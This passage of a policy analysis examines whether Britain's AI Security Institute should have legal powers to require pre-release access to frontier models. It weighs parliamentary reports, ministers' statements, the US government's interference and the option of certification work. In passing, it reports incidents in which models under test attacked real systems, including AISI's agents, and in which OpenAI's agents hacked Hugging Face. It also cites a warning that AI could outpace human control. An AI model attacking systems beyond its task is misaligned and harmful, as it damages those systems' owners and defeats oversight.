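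Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He added that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Later that month, models under test attacked real systems, including AISI's own agents. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that Narayan still defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law. Less than a month later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

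Parliament pressed harder in the autumn:

- On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data.
- On 14 September a committee of MPs and peers called for immediate government action in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Heaton, it wanted an AI law and a single independent regulator.
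- The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also presented a private member's bill on AI that month. Such bills rarely become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.
- On 18 November another committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They included the lack of any power to demand access to a model or to halt its release.

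Ministers gave mixed signals in reply. Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In an October speech, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

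On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He can agree with Narayan's promise only if he thinks such a law is unnecessary or would do more harm than good.

### What could "statutory footing" mean?

People use this phrase for different proposals. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer wanted a statutory footing for general principles on AI, which would not by itself give AISI access to any model. For AISI itself, the phrase could mean any of four things:

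- **A permanent legal existence.** An Act would set out AISI's job, so ministers could not abolish it or change its purpose without going back to Parliament.
- **A right to information.** Developers would have to tell AISI about planned releases, their own test results and serious incidents, but could keep the model.
- **A duty to submit models.** Developers would have to give AISI a model for a set period before releasing it in Britain.
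- **A power to stop a release.** AISI or a minister could forbid a company to offer a model in Britain.

Establishing AISI permanently in law would protect it from ministers, who renamed it and changed its priorities in 2025 and moved it to another department in 2026. It would not give developers any new obligations to AISI.

A right to information is the least demanding of the proposals that would bind companies. Ministers will not say whether xAI and Meta refused to give AISI their models, and this right would have shown whether they had. It could also cover evidence that companies prefer to keep private. Byrne complained to Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript Byrne published.

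A duty to submit models would be harder to write. eWeek points out that the law would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, login details and internet access. It would also have to set how many days AISI gets, whether the developer must switch off the safeguards, and whether an "experimental" launch counts as a release. If the law left these points open, a company could comply by handing over a chatbot with all its safeguards on the day before launch.

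A power to stop releases would make AISI, or whichever body held it, a regulator. That body might have to defend a ban in court with evidence from ten or twelve runs of a test. It is also unclear when anyone would use the power. Even AISI's alarming result for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been weak grounds for a ban, because OpenAI put safeguards on the public version.

### Which gaps would a law have closed?

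The best argument for compulsion is that voluntary access fails when a company is in a hurry or under pressure from someone else, which may be when a test matters most. The table shows how the known and suspected gaps would have fared under a simple hypothetical law, already in force at the time, that required developers to submit every frontier model before offering it in Britain.

| Gap | Would the duty have closed it? | Reason |
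|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, early 2024 | Probably | People in Britain could use their models |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Very likely, if experimental releases counted | Google had opened the model to the public, and its AI subsidiary has its headquarters in London |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Only if the law covered every version of a model | Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in Britain, but it did offer Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards |
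| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 (probable gap) | Uncertain | The White House wanted to review new models first |

The dates weaken the case against Labour's delay in particular. The gaps of early 2024 came before Labour took office, and even a bill introduced in its first months would probably not have been in force by March 2025. Labour's promised law could realistically have closed only the gaps of September 2026, which are the hardest for a British law to reach.

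If Britain had required two weeks of access before any British release, Anthropic could have satisfied both governments by launching Opus 5.5 in the United States on 22 September and in Britain some weeks later, after the American review and AISI's tests. AISI would then have tested a model that people elsewhere were already using. Its findings could still have led to fixes before the British launch, but the delay would not have protected Britain from an attacker using the model from another country.

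A law might still have changed how the companies answered the White House. Reportedly, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to the request. If a British law had been in force, they could have replied that holding a model back would be illegal in an important market. The US government would then have had to back down or issue a formal order, as it did in June with its export controls. A British Act could not have overridden such an order. The American companies would almost certainly have obeyed it and, if necessary, kept the model out of Britain.

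The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, yet the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release either. This is weak evidence against the value of legal powers, because ENISA does not hold those powers and Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations. It does suggest that having an AI law is not enough to get a foreign government's testers early access.

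Compulsion has two other advantages that are not in the table. It would treat companies equally. At present, a developer that cooperates uses staff time and risks bad publicity, both of which a rival can avoid by not taking part. AISI would also have less reason to worry that a harsh finding could lose it access to the next model.

One of Narayan's own examples helps the case for compulsion. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used the story to argue that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. However, the 1833 Act also let the inspectors enter a mill without its owner's permission, and AISI has experts but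 no comparable right of entry.

### What does voluntary cooperation buy?

Speed is one benefit of working without legal powers. AISI began testing unreleased models within about three months of its creation, while Labour has gone more than two years without producing a bill. A voluntary arrangement can also change as quickly as the technology. A law drafted in 2024 with chatbots in mind might have barely covered agents, which caused most of the trouble in 2026. Parliament could address this by setting out the principle in an Act and letting ministers update the technical rules, but passing the Act would still take time.

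Companies have also given AISI more than a law would probably require. The law firm Burges Salmon credits deep access and sustained contact between the testers and the companies with finding more sophisticated weaknesses and getting them fixed faster. That kind of cooperation is hard to write into law, and a company that resented a legal duty might do the minimum and deal with AISI through its lawyers.

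A legal minimum for access could exist alongside voluntary help. A company that values AISI's advice would still have the same reason to ask for it if a law were passed. Voluntary access has also sometimes been brief. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, and a legal minimum of two weeks would have given it at least six more.

Reynolds argued instead that companies might stop offering their best models in Britain. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as telling the BBC that a legal step which lost Britain access to frontier models "would be counterproductive". He said no single country could pass such a law by itself, because companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and later in China. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he spoke after a week of warnings about AI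 from MI6 and the prime minister.

There is a real risk that legal powers would lead companies to delay or withhold models from Britain. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain almost four months before launching it in the EU, where the Irish data-protection regulator had raised questions. But the EU did get Bard, and a short test is a small burden compared with losing a large market. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company might be more willing to delay a release there. How many would do so depends on the law, because companies have far more reason to avoid a country that can ban their products than one that asks for two weeks with a model they were going to test anyway.

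Britain has also lost access without passing any law. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide because of an American directive. Byrne referred to such delays when he questioned Narayan in July (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Narayan answered that Britain should gain bargaining power by securing enough of the foreign technology it needs, buying from more than one supplier, and building some technology itself, including in trust and safety.

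AISI fits that plan because it has expertise that American companies and officials may want. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI's expertise did not prevent the White House's request, but it may have made the request easier to reverse.

The government used a similar argument about jurisdiction when it rejected an emergency "kill switch" in September. It said that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a strong objection to a power to stop releases but a weaker one to a duty to submit models, because a repair made after AISI's tests can protect a model's users everywhere.

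On balance, legislation would struggle to reproduce the voluntary system's best results, but it could fairly easily prevent the worst failures that come from a company's own choice. A narrow law could combine a right to information with a short, fixed testing period, and leave release decisions to the companies. It would put little of the voluntary cooperation at risk, but it would not settle a disagreement with the US government.

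### What is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for?

The nearest thing to AI legislation before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the security of essential services. In October 2026, when the bill was in the House of Lords, Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill's protections against AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. The ideas included identifying and reporting near misses, and investigating AI incidents so that others can learn from them. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and service operators.

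The bill's rules apply to organisations such as hospitals, energy suppliers and water companies, and the bill adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All these organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If ministers extend this duty to near misses, a hospital might have to report that an AI agent had almost shut down one of its systems. AISI could learn a lot from such reports about how models fail in use, but only after the models had been released.

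On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced an amendment that would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. Neither that amendment nor the ideas from October would require a frontier developer to give AISI a model.

### AISI's letter and the government's response

The day before that announcement, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had sent Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI development. Burnham read parts of it to MPs. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They saw "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to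 The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This warning shows a weakness in a law based on release. A powerful model that a company uses to build the next one could cause harm months before any customer sees it, or even if the company never sells it. A duty to submit models before release would not cover that period. The business committee made the same distinction when it listed controls on training and internal use as a separate gap from access to models.

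Burnham published the letter and responded the same day. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. His four proposed guardrails were human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. His office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

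AISI had the prime minister's attention, a form of influence that needs no legal powers. The letter's effect is less clear, because Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he said his statement also drew on conversations with other leaders and with AI companies. None of the measures announced that day requires a developer to give AISI anything.

An international agreement could in principle solve the problem that defeats a British law, because the US government would have accepted the same rules. But it would need the consent of the US president, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

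### Should AISI rely less on early access?

If neither a law nor goodwill can guarantee early access, AISI could do more work that does not depend on such access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend. They want AISI to support British companies that test and certify AI systems, an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would help set the requirements for systems used in critical services such as power and water, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the testing companies that met them. AISI would also do more research on how to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the work with industry would need a political decision to widen AISI's role.

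One advantage of the plan, which its proponents do not stress, is that the government buys AI systems and could refuse any that had not passed suitable tests. That would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate without a general duty to submit models. The pressure would be modest, since a company could decide that British public contracts were not worth the trouble. But the White House could not remove it by asking a developer to keep a model from AISI.

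AISI would lose something by moving too far in this direction. It can measure general progress well enough with models already on sale, but it needs the developer's help to test a model with its safeguards off, and early access to find a flaw before the public can exploit it. Certification would also take time from the same hundred or so specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue persuasively that AISI needs a role that would survive another loss of access, but less persuasively that other work could replace what early access provides.
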